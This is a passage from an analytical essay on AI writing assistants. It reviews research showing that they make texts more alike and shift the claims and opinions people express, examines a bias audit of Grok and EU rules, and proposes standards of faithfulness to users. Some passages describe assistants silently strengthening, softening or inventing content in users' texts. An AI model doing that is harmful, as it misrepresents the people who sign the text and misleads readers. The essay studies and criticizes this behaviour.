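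Friends and newspapers also influence us by chance, but we usually know that a friend has an opinion and can allow for it, whereas most people in these experiments thought the assistant was balanced. The case for treating the change as discovery would be strongest if a writer learned which arguments the assistant had left out, considered them, and still held the new view some weeks later. None of the co-writing experiments followed people for that long.

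People without a settled view have the greatest need to write in order to find out what they think. If self-perception theory is right, an assistant can also shape their opinions most easily. They can't check the final text against an earlier opinion because they never had one. Their approval of the text may be sincere, but it can't show whether they would have reached the same view alone.

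## What happens when many people use the same assistant

Suppose 200 parents write to the school board about phones, and they all use the same assistant. Each parent reads the letter, finds nothing wrong with it and sends it. The board gets 200 fluent letters that make similar points in a similar order, and it can't easily tell the furious parents from the mildly worried ones. If 150 of the letters mention loneliness, that may be because 150 parents have lonely children or because the assistant often suggests loneliness.

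An assistant can make letters more alike while changing each one only slightly. Suppose it moves every letter a fifth of the way towards its default level of formality, which is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A chatty letter at 0.2 goes up to 0.3 and a stiff one at 0.9 comes down to 0.86, and few parents would object to either change. But the differences between letters all shrink by a fifth, and the variance in formality (the average squared distance from the mean) falls by 36%.

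### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Evaluators rated their stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. The stories were also more similar to one another than stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

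How developers train a model seems to affect how similar its users' writing becomes. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. Most of the effect came from the text InstructGPT wrote, while the text people wrote themselves stayed as varied as when they worked alone. This suggests that preference training reduces variety somewhat, although InstructGPT had also learned from example answers written by people, which could have had the same effect.

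### How much variety rewriting removes

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts, most of them published texts that they tracked over time. For their experiment on variety, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. They scored the complexity of each text and compared the variance before and after rewriting.

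The paper reports statistically significant falls in variance of 21% to 50%. That is a fall of about 11% to 29% in standard deviation, which is closer to what people mean by spread. The main table covers twelve combinations of model, source and request (either to rephrase the text or to correct its syntax and grammar). Ten show a significant fall, though one of these is nearer 18%, below the paper's stated range. Gemini's rephrasing of the Reddit stories produced a fall that could be chance, and Llama's grammar corrections made the abstracts more varied. All three models are now several generations old.

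Sourati and colleagues also trained programs to guess a writer's age, gender, politics and personality from the original texts. On the rewritten texts, the programs' accuracy score dropped by about six points on average but stayed above chance. Rewriting made writers seem older, more often male and less empathetic, and the programs more often took Republicans for Democrats. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that this could make language-based assessments less reliable in recruitment and mental healthcare. Sourati and colleagues accept that the loss also has a benefit, since a job applicant might be glad that an employer's software can't guess their age.

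Their evidence that rewriting erased particular links between words and traits is weaker. For example, people who value loyalty used slightly more words about friends, with a correlation of .075 before rewriting and .060 after. The second correlation is not statistically significant, but it is only slightly lower than the first.

### Diwali without the goddess

Rewriting can also make one group of writers sound more like another. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others had inline suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell the model to favour any culture.

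The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To find out which group's writing had shifted toward the other's, the researchers compared Indians using AI with Americans writing alone, and Americans using AI with Indians writing alone. AI moved the Indians' writing toward the Americans' unaided style (*d* = 0.22) more than it moved the Americans' writing toward the Indians' (*d* = 0.12).

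One Indian participant writing about Diwali without the assistant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who had the assistant wrote about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Someone writing about biryani without the assistant explained that they cook it in the Malabar style with nutmeg, and serve it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another participant, writing with AI, praised its "rich flavors and spices". Nothing in the assisted versions is false, and a participant rereading them would have had little reason to complain.

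The change went beyond food and festivals. A program that guessed the writer's country from the leave requests alone was right 83% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it. Fixing grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because AI reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

However, the sample was small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI. The comparison of unaided texts used 2,784 pairs from 53 people, and the significance test treated the pairs as independent, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The evidence that AI changed people's choices is even weaker. The model's first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi, and three Indian participants with AI chose sushi, while none without it did. The first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who chose it was barely higher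 with AI (13.9%) than without it (12.5%).

### What published writing shows

If assistants narrow writing as much as these experiments suggest, published texts should have become more alike since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Sourati and colleagues looked for this in Reddit stories, local American news articles and computer science abstracts since 2018. Variance in complexity fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, but in the abstracts it was already falling. The amount of AI-written text helped predict later falls in variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news. The best prediction for Reddit used a delay of up to 20 months in a series of only 83 months, so it is weak evidence that AI-written text caused the decline there.

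*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) found little sign of convergence in the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. From 2021–2023 to 2024–2026, a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 19%, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. Kosch and colleagues take this as evidence against homogenization. But both measures describe variety within each paper, and papers can all use a wider vocabulary while growing more alike. This happened to the personal stories in van Nuenen's experiment when three different models revised them.

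Their best test of convergence counts four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper. In a matched sample from each year, the share of such phrases was about 0.39% from 2009 to 2020. It rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT, and it disappeared when use of such tools was probably highest.

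Writers may also be adapting. "Delve", a word widely taken as a sign of AI, appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in the 2022 papers, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore", which people mock less, kept rising. The papers did change a great deal, enough that a program could distinguish those from 2024–2026 from those from 2021–2023 using only function words. But if a whole field changes its style together, its papers can remain as different from one another as they were.

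The convergence that Utami and Sasano found in research abstracts also began early. Their program correctly identified the authors' native language in 73% of computational linguistics abstracts published up to 2015 and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the fall came before 2023, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. They connect the earlier fall with neural machine translation, which became widely available in 2016.

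The experiments give better evidence of lost variety than the published record does, because published authors choose what to keep from an assistant, and co-authors and reviewers also influence the final text.

### How a small push can spread

An assistant that leans to one side of an issue also moves the average opinion people express. Tsirtsis and colleagues found such leanings when language models edited social media posts, and they built a mathematical model of what might happen next. Their model extends a standard model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

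Each person *i* starts with an opinion *x*ᵢ(0) between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, they form a new opinion from their original one and from what their contacts seem to think:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ(*t*)

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is how much person *j* influences person *i*, and a person's weights add up to 1. The readers never see *j*'s actual opinion *x*ⱼ, only the opinion *y*ⱼ in the post after AI has edited it. In the simplest version, the edit pulls every opinion towards a point ν that the assistant treats as neutral:

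*y* = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

The pull gets weaker as *m* gets closer to 1. The same arithmetic applied to the parents' letters, where *m* was 0.8 and ν was 0.7.

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5 and λ is 0.3. The assistant makes the average post read as 0.54, a one-off bias of 0.04. Readers give these posts a weight of 0.7, so the average opinion rises to 0.528. In the next round, people start from 0.528, the assistant raises the average post to about 0.562, and the average opinion rises again. Each rise is smaller than the last, and the average opinion settles at about 0.564.

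If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the final shift equals the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

With these numbers, the factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.59, so the bias of 0.04 becomes a shift of about 0.064. Much depends on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness λ | Factor (*m* = 0.8) | Final shift from a one-off bias of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.129 |
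| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.033 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.016 |

When *m* is 0.8, a network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.44. Above that, people hold on to their original opinions so firmly that the final shift is smaller than the bias in the posts. The average never moves past ν.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, replacing the straight-line formula with curves estimated from Gemma 3 12B's actual edits. For the topic of abortion, they compared a network in which 60% of users had the model edit their posts with one in which nobody did. They varied how stubborn people were and how many leaned each way at the start. In the most extreme case, the long-run shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. The straight-line formula gives a factor that high only if λ is about 0.1 or lower, meaning people have almost no attachment to their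 original view. The ratio can also be large because the one-off bias is small.

The simulation assumes that the 60% use the assistant for every post and never stop, that readers take each edited post at face value, and that no news or outside event intervenes. The researchers also invented the starting opinions, which cluster around 0.25 and 0.75. Experiments with people support Friedkin and Johnsen's model, but Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this extension on a real platform. People's views may be harder to change than the simulation assumes, since eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot hardly changed anyone's view in an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. LinkedIn withdrew its button for improving posts, the researchers' main real example, in 2026.

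### One line in Grok's instructions

An assistant can also change how people understand a post without altering it. On X, the "Explain this post" button asks the Grok model for background, and X has published the instructions it gives the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues used these instructions to have Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170, and GPT-5.4 classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

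For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated explanations of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38 points.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The third is to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for boldly ignoring what others think.) This guideline added about 20 points to the gap, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may never have intended the effect. The posts date from 2016 and cover one topic, so the audit can't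 show how Grok treats posts on other topics.

With an ordinary writing assistant, a hidden instruction like this would change drafts instead of explanations, and each user would see only their own.

### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law largely fails to address this kind of bias. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) likewise call it a form of influence that "the law has yet to catch up with" in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*.

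The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, so their paper is wrong to describe it as not yet in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, because of an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

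| Rule | Does it apply now? | Would it cover a slanted edit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | Yes | Only if the edit distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties for the most powerful models | Yes | Open to argument |
| AI Act, disclosure of AI-generated text | Yes | Sometimes, but a label doesn't reveal a slant |
| AI Act, high-risk systems meant to influence votes | From December 2027 | Not if influencing votes isn't the intended purpose |
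| Digital Services Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes | Open to argument, and only for very large platforms and search engines |

Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased edits do not count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, because the Act's examples concern matters such as illegal, false or discriminatory content. But the Act's definition is broader than its examples and includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. The voluntary code of practice for these models also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. This refers to the strategic distortion of beliefs, which would fit a company's deliberate instruction better than an unintended bias.

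The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, which a text can have without being false. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that biased edits might fall under this rule, but they want research showing actual harm first, and they doubt that the EU would enforce the rule against American companies. The EU did fine X €120 million in 2025 for other breaches of the Act.

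The disclosure rules are the most relevant to faithfulness. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, but exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the meaning of the user's input. An assistant that turned a post against feminism into one supporting it would presumably lose the exemption, but its provider would only have to mark the text as AI-generated.

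The researchers are mostly right about unintended bias, despite the error about the date. None of these rules expressly requires a provider to test whether its edits favor one side.

### Whose loss it is

An assistant can reduce variety while staying faithful to every user. If thousands of Japanese scientists ask for abstracts that sound native, and get them, the abstracts will become more alike even though every scientist has what they wanted. An assistant could also misrepresent everyone without reducing variety, by making random changes to their opinions. Lost variety is therefore a separate harm from unfaithfulness, and much of it falls on people other than the user, such as the school board.

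*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes convergence on a shared AI style as an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on others. In the paper's model, writers decide how far to move towards the shared style. Their choice depends on the weights they give to gaining clarity and polish (*b*), losing authenticity (*c*), and being distinguishable from other writers (*θ*). Each writer considers their own distinctiveness but ignores that their move also makes other writers less distinct.

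If *b* is 3, *c* is 2 and *θ* is 1 for everyone, each writer will move halfway to the shared style, although the group would be best off if everyone moved a third of the way. If *b* is only 2 and the other values stay the same, each writer will still move a third of the way, although the group would be best off if nobody moved. If *θ* is 0, which seems right for safety instructions but not for wedding speeches, each writer's choice is also best for the group, and convergence is just useful standardisation.

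The model contains no data about real writers, so it can't show how much distinctiveness is worth. It also casts some doubt on a common fear, which Sourati and colleagues share, that variety will keep shrinking as companies train new language models on text that older ones influenced. In the model, if all writers conform equally, retraining changes the shared style but doesn't bring writers closer together, because each is still drawn toward their own preferred style. This wouldn't protect people who lose that preference after years of using an assistant.

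When an assistant makes writing less varied, it sometimes also fails the individual user. If it drops a regional expression that the writer wanted to keep, both the writer and the wider language lose something, and a more faithful assistant would prevent both losses. Similarly, a job applicant who asks for a better cover letter presumably wants to stand out. If the employer receives 300 letters with much the same opening, the assistant has let the applicants down, even if each letter is accurate and well written. No applicant could discover this by checking only their own letter, because the problem is its similarity to the others.

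## Which kind of faithfulness an assistant owes its user

If an applicant asks an assistant to polish a letter and the result opens like 300 others, the assistant has followed the instruction without fully serving its purpose. Translators have long argued about the gap between instruction and purpose, but their answers help only where an assistant's job resembles theirs.

### Where the comparison with translation fails

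A translator has to replace every word because the reader doesn't know the original language. An assistant revising an English letter in English could return it unchanged, so each change it makes needs a reason. Jerome could defend his addition about misusing a position by pointing out that a literal version was hard to understand, but English grammar doesn't require an assistant to change "one term" to "permanently". Schleiermacher's advice to keep a work foreign also mostly doesn't apply, though a regional use of "kindly" deserves some of the same protection.

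The author of the text is usually present when an assistant edits it, and can read both versions and object. Nord and Berger had to guess what John meant about the light and the darkness, but an assistant can ask the user. The court interpreter's rule of asking instead of guessing therefore suits assistants better than most translators.

But people can object only to what they notice. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024), a paper on designing software so that people can catch an AI's bad choices, explains that noticing a change requires remembering the earlier state and comparing it with the new one. It cites the experiment in which people watching students pass a ball failed to see a man in a gorilla suit. A parent checking whether a letter sounds polite may miss the word "permanently". The lesson from translation history about small, fluent changes therefore still applies when the author is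 there to object.

Parshley translated a book Beauvoir had already finished, *The Second Sex*, but a writing assistant's user may hand over a rough draft or three notes and want them to become something else. Dryden compared the translator to a portrait painter, who has no right to correct the sitter's features. A user may ask for such corrections, but Dryden's distinction between amplifying a thought and altering it is still useful. When the user supplies only notes, the assistant has less to be faithful to, so it depends more on knowing the purpose, the audience and the limits of the job. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI distorted readers' impressions by an average of 10.2 points out of 100 when it worked from the writer's bullet points, about twice as much as when it rewrote a full paragraph.

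Finally, Parshley's client and his author were different people who wanted different things. Nord's principle of loyalty protects the author in such conflicts. A parent who asks for help with their own letter is both client and author, but loyalty still matters because the person who types "make it punchier" at midnight also has to defend the letter at the next board meeting. There may also be another client. An employer can require staff to use an assistant that makes everyone sound upbeat, and the company that writes an assistant's hidden instructions has purposes of its own, as Knopf did. In those cases, loyalty protects the user as it protects the author of a translated book.

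### What an assistant could align with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. Gabriel had much more powerful systems in mind, but the distinctions also apply when the parent asks an assistant to make a letter about phones "sound better".

| Align with | The assistant does | With the parent's letter, it might |
|---|---|---|
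| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Make the letter sound better by any means |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | Make the letter clearer and keep the one-term trial |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | Use the bold style the parent accepted last time |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Argue for whatever the parent would want after reading the research |
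| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Suggest talking to the boy's teacher first |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as I or my society would define it | Consider what is fair to the other children |

Gabriel uses the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it, to warn against following instructions too literally. Intentions are a better guide, but people can intend something harmful or act on bad information. Revealed preferences are hard to read, because many different aims can explain the same behaviour. A parent who accepted three bold rewrites may like bold prose, or may have been in a hurry. Informed preferences exclude those based on factual mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Interests don't settle what a person is entitled to do, since stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel favours values,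 which can combine respect for people's choices with limits on them, but someone then has to decide whose values count.

The lower rows of the table have another drawback for a writing assistant. If the assistant writes what it would be wise or fair for the parent to think, the letter no longer reports what the parent thinks. Concern for the parent's interests, or for other people, can justify a warning or a refusal, but not rewriting the parent's opinion without telling them. Intent-faithfulness therefore belongs closest to expressed intentions.

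### Five standards

The simplest standard is to obey the literal instruction, which is easy to check when the instruction is exact. If a student asks only for grammar corrections, an assistant that deletes a "perhaps" has broken the instruction. But most requests are looser. Taken literally, "make this sound better" allows an assistant to change a ban into a permanent ban, and "make it shorter" allows it to delete the condition attached to someone's offer to pay.

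Copy-editors often prefer to change as little as possible. In *Our Copyediting Philosophy*, the managing editor of the literary magazine The Cincinnati Review says the goal is to "make the least amount of change possible". The editor once corrected comma splices ruthlessly, but now sees that writers sometimes use them for effect. Gabriel's scheme has no separate row for minimal change, which is a precaution for someone who isn't sure what the writer intends.

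The precaution protects the parent only if the editor counts changes to claims, because replacing "for one term" with "permanent" changes very few words. Restraint can also serve a writer badly. ASBPE's *Editors have moral obligation to their writers* (2017), from an American association of business editors, quotes Michael Swaine, who edits a journal for software developers: "Fidelity to the text and to the author are not the same thing." Swaine thinks an edit sometimes expresses the author's intention better than the author did.

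A more ambitious standard is Abdulhai and colleagues' aim of writing what the person would have written with more time and effort. This is close to Gabriel's informed preferences, and to Dryden's hope of making Virgil speak as he would have in Dryden's England. It suits the many people who use an assistant because they are busy. But time also changes opinions. If an assistant had correctly predicted the second draft of the student who turned against self-driving cars, it would have changed the student's position before the student did. No one can check the prediction either, because the user asked for help to avoid writing that version.

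*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a philosophical critique of building AI around what people prefer, suggests narrowing this aim by distinguishing two reasons preferences change. People may want something different because they have learned more or reasoned better, or because they have come to value different things. In the second case, the new preference is no better informed than the old one. An assistant can reasonably fix a clumsy sentence that the writer would have fixed with another hour, but it shouldn't revise the text to fit values the writer might have adopted in that time.

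Under a fourth standard, an assistant writes what the author would endorse after seeing every change. This also resembles informed preferences, but the author needs to know only what the assistant changed. The parent can notice "one term" next to "permanently" without reading any research on phone bans. *From Intention to Text* (2026) describes WriteFlow, an academic writing tool that lets users compare versions and accept or reject suggestions. One participant wanted to use it to "maintain my intention in the writing", which is encouraging but only one person's impression.

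An author who endorses every change may still not endorse the result, since suggestions they agree with can add up to a different essay, as Bhat and colleagues found. The author would have to judge the whole text as well as the edits. What people endorse can also shift as they write.

The last standard is to serve the brief while staying loyal to the author. The assistant works out the purpose, audience and limits from the request and its context, and acts accordingly. It never reverses what the author means to say, and it discloses any departure from that meaning. In Gabriel's terms, it follows expressed intentions within limits set by the author's values and other people's claims. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly argues that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than simply satisfy preferences. A good assistant doesn't presume to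 know what the user wants, leaves hard choices to them, and respects other people too.

Under this standard, the assistant could justify almost any edit by inferring a convenient brief. Vermeer's purpose rule had the same problem. The standard needs a default for cases where the assistant isn't sure what the brief is.

### Seven requests

The table applies the five standards to seven invented requests. The entries are predictions from the definitions, not test results.

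| Request | Literal instruction | Least change | More time | Endorsed changes | Brief with loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone letter: "make this sound better" | Any better-sounding letter | Fix slips, keep "maybe" | Guess how the parent's view would develop | Offer firmer wording | Clearer letter, still one term |
| Job application: "make this sound native" | Native-sounding English | Leave odd but correct phrases | Tidier non-native English | Offer changes the applicant may not be able to judge | Native-sounding English, same experience |
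| Angry email: "tidy this up" | Tidy but still furious | Correct the spelling | Probably calmer | Whatever the writer accepts tonight | Keep the complaint, point out the insult |
| Notice that contradicts itself: "proofread this" | Leave both statements | Leave both statements | Pick one | Offer one for approval | Ask which is right |
| Speech from three notes: "write this up" | Any speech that uses all three | Barely a speech | Include memories the assistant doesn't have | Invent stories for approval | Leave gaps for the real stories |
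| Leaflet with a wrong date: "check the grammar" | Leave the date | Leave the date | Correct it, if the writer would have checked | Suggest the right date | Point out the error |
| Phone letter: "make this more persuasive" | Whatever persuades | Too little to persuade | The parent's best case | Bolder claims, if accepted | A better case for one term |

The first request turns on whether "maybe" expresses doubt or politeness, which the assistant could settle with one question.

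The job applicant might still write non-native English after another week, so an edit limited to what they could write with more time would give them less than they asked for. Assistants can readily make writing sound native. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the odds that readers took writers for native English speakers were about four times as high when the writers used AI. Those writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their background came across, but this applicant has asked for it. The assistant must still preserve the applicant's claims. It must not change "I helped to run the laboratory" to "I ran the laboratory", and the applicant may not notice the difference. Explaining the change in their first language would make their approval better informed.

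Suppose the angry email is to a colleague who took credit for the writer's work. In the same experiment, AI made writers seem less angry by 3.7 points out of 100 and friendlier by 4.5. If the anger is part of the message, toning it down misrepresents the writer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that an assistant might dissuade a person who wishes harm out of anger, but most angry people only want someone to know that they are angry. The assistant can fix the spelling, point out that "thief" may cause trouble, and offer a calmer version. An email written the next day isn't necessarily more authentic, because waiting may bring out the writer's considered view or just their fear of confrontation.

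A club secretary's notice says that a trip is free for members, then asks members for £5. The text alone doesn't show which statement the secretary meant. Under CIEP's *Code of Practice*, written for British editors and proofreaders, copy-editors query or remove inconsistencies and confirm with the author when they resolve an ambiguity. An assistant that silently picks one price may pick the wrong one, and the notice will look more reliable than it did with the contradiction.

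A user asks an assistant to write a retirement speech from three notes: "thirty years", "the flood" and "never late". The assistant doesn't know what happened in the flood, but a speech that barely mentions it will be dull, so the assistant may well make up a story. The user might approve it because it sounds like the sort of thing that happened. A faithful draft would leave a gap marked "what did she do during the flood?" and look less finished.

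In the leaflet, a councillor has written that the library opened in 1987, but it opened in 1978. The councillor means to say 1987 and also means to tell the truth, so the two intentions conflict. The CIEP asks copy-editors to raise factual errors with the client or author. A silent correction would probably please the councillor, but the assistant might be wrong, and the councillor might still say 1987 at the opening of the new wing. A disputed opinion is different because an assistant that "corrects" the parent's view that phones harm friendships only replaces that view with another.

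A user who asks for more persuasive writing does invite a change in strength. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI paragraphs shifted their agreement 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than human paragraphs did. AI had no significant advantage where it had distorted impressions of the writer only a little, but a 2.87-point advantage where it had distorted them a lot.

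This could mean that AI persuades by misrepresenting people. But AI distorted impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so in those cases its version may also have been more persuasive because the original was poorly written. The experiment doesn't show how persuasive a faithful revision can be. An assistant can still put the parent's best reason first, cut the padding and ask what else the parent has seen at school. A parent who wants to persuade the board has accepted a firmer tone, but hasn't asked for a longer ban.

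Serving the brief loyally handles these cases best, partly because it lets the assistant ask the user questions. But asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the assistant also needs to know what to do when the user hasn't told it.

### The case for preserving claims

A sensible default would be to keep what the draft claims, and how strongly it claims it, unless the user asks for something else. The assistant would flag any change to either. The argument for this has three premises:

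1. A text commits the person who signs it.
2. Assistants' changes to claims tend to go in one direction, and users often don't notice them.
3. A user's approval doesn't by itself show that the text says what they meant.

If these are true, silent changes will leave people answerable for claims they never chose to make, and their approval won't reliably reveal it.

### The signature commits the signer

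Philosophical work on spokespeople supports the first premise. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig argues that a spokesperson's statement commits the person they represent as if that person had made it. If Richard Nixon's spokesman passed on something Nixon knew was false, Nixon was the one responsible for the falsehood.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, point out that people can use AI to generate assertions on their behalf. They argue that current language models can't assert anything themselves, partly because people who deal with a model can't sanction it. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, also hold that ChatGPT can't assert or promise. So if an assistant adds an offer to supervise the playground on Fridays, only the parent has made that offer.

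Ludwig also raises the best objection. Spokespeople who choose their own words are like ghostwriters, and their employers can't have intended every detail. Reporters usually attribute such a spokesperson's words to the spokesperson, not the employer. Perhaps the sender of an AI-drafted letter is likewise committed only to its gist.

But everyone can see the spokesperson at the podium, whereas the letter carries only the parent's name, and the parent could have read it before sending it. People seem to accept this responsibility even when the words don't feel like theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports that users didn't feel they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. Ludwig's point does limit what the default should cover, because a reasonable reader will hold the parent to the length of the ban but hardly to the choice between "assist" and "help".

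### The changes lean one way and go unnoticed

The experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues and by Belem and colleagues support the first half of the second premise. Models shifted posts towards particular sides of an issue and raised the certainty of statements more often than they lowered it.

Evidence also suggests that people don't look closely. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a tool for long documents that asks users to confirm AI changes before applying them, but many participants said they often accepted suggestions without close inspection. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-generated abstracts than in human-written ones, mostly because of qualities of the text such as readability. Authors with doctorates were an exception and edited the AI abstracts more. People seem to correct fluent text less, except perhaps when they know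 the genre well.

Human editors also make sentences more definite and cut qualifications, and ASBPE reports that the editor has the last word in a dispute. One could object that holding software to a stricter rule seems unfair.

The rule isn't stricter than the one editors set themselves, however. In its *Professional Editorial Standards*, Editors Canada expects editors to make all changes "without altering the intended meaning", to use an agreed system for showing their edits, and to negotiate significant ones. A code shows only what a profession promises, not whether its members do it. A fair comparison would give the same drafts to assistants and professional copy-editors and count the claims each group changed. If the editors changed more, that would be a reason to hold them to their own rule.

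Scale also matters. If 200 parents each ask a different friend for help, some friends will harden the letter and others will soften it. If they all ask the same model, any bias it has will affect all 200 letters. People who learned to write from the same schoolbooks share biases too, so the contrast isn't perfect.

A second objection is that models are improving and may soon stop changing users' claims. In that case the default will be almost no burden, because there will be almost no changes to flag.

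### Approval is weak evidence

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a Swedish park rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper form. The researchers then asked them to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. A hidden slip of paper had reversed two statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to want it allowed. Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one reversal, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original view.

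In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried something similar with AI text. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers. On some trials, they then saw the answer they had rejected and were asked why they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant picked a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the answer they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Developers collect this kind of judgement for preference training, so the weakness affects how models learn as well as how people check their output.

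The rate of missed changes in these experiments doesn't apply directly to an assistant's edits, because the participants believed they were looking at their own answers, while someone who asks for a revision expects changes. The rate also varies between experiments. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of the altered political answers in one experiment and 41% in another, possibly because people find a computer fault easier to believe in than a paper form whose answers have changed. People also notice more when they hold strong views. Hall and colleagues found that people missed only about a third of the reversals when they had chosen the end of the scale. A campaigner's approval of a letter about phones is therefore better evidence that the letter says what they mean than the approval of someone who has never thought much about the subject.

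The strongest objection to this premise is that users say they are satisfied. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study usually preferred the AI paragraph to their own, often because they thought it reflected their opinion better. Telling them they are wrong seems presumptuous, and some of them were surely right.

But people can like a text as a whole and still object to some of its effects. On a scale of acceptability from 0 to 100, the same writers gave an average of 81 to AI making their writing clearer, and 35 to AI making their political views seem more extreme. When an assistant flags a changed claim, users can still keep the change, so a parent who likes "permanently" can leave it in.

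Flags may not help, even if all three premises are true. Participants clicked through the confirmations in *TreeWriter*, and general warnings had no reliable effect on Röttger and colleagues' writers. Highlighting may work better, since one *TreeWriter* participant said the highlighted changes made versions quicker to compare. Flags also need to be rare. Editors Canada tells editors to keep their queries to a minimum, and an assistant could flag only changes in who, how much, how long and how sure.

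The doubt about flags doesn't apply to the other half of the default. If the assistant keeps "for one term", the letter will be right on that point even if the parent sends it unread. But keeping the draft's wording is worse for writers whose drafts understate what they think. A parent who wrote "maybe" out of politeness will get a weaker letter than they wanted, unless they explain this or the assistant offers to drop the word.

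### What the reader is owed

An assistant shouldn't always keep a writer's claims, because some may be lies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also other people's preferences, goals and well-being. For writing assistants, those other people are mostly readers, who can do little to protect themselves. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people correctly identified 67% of the human-written posts but only 43% of the AI-altered ones.

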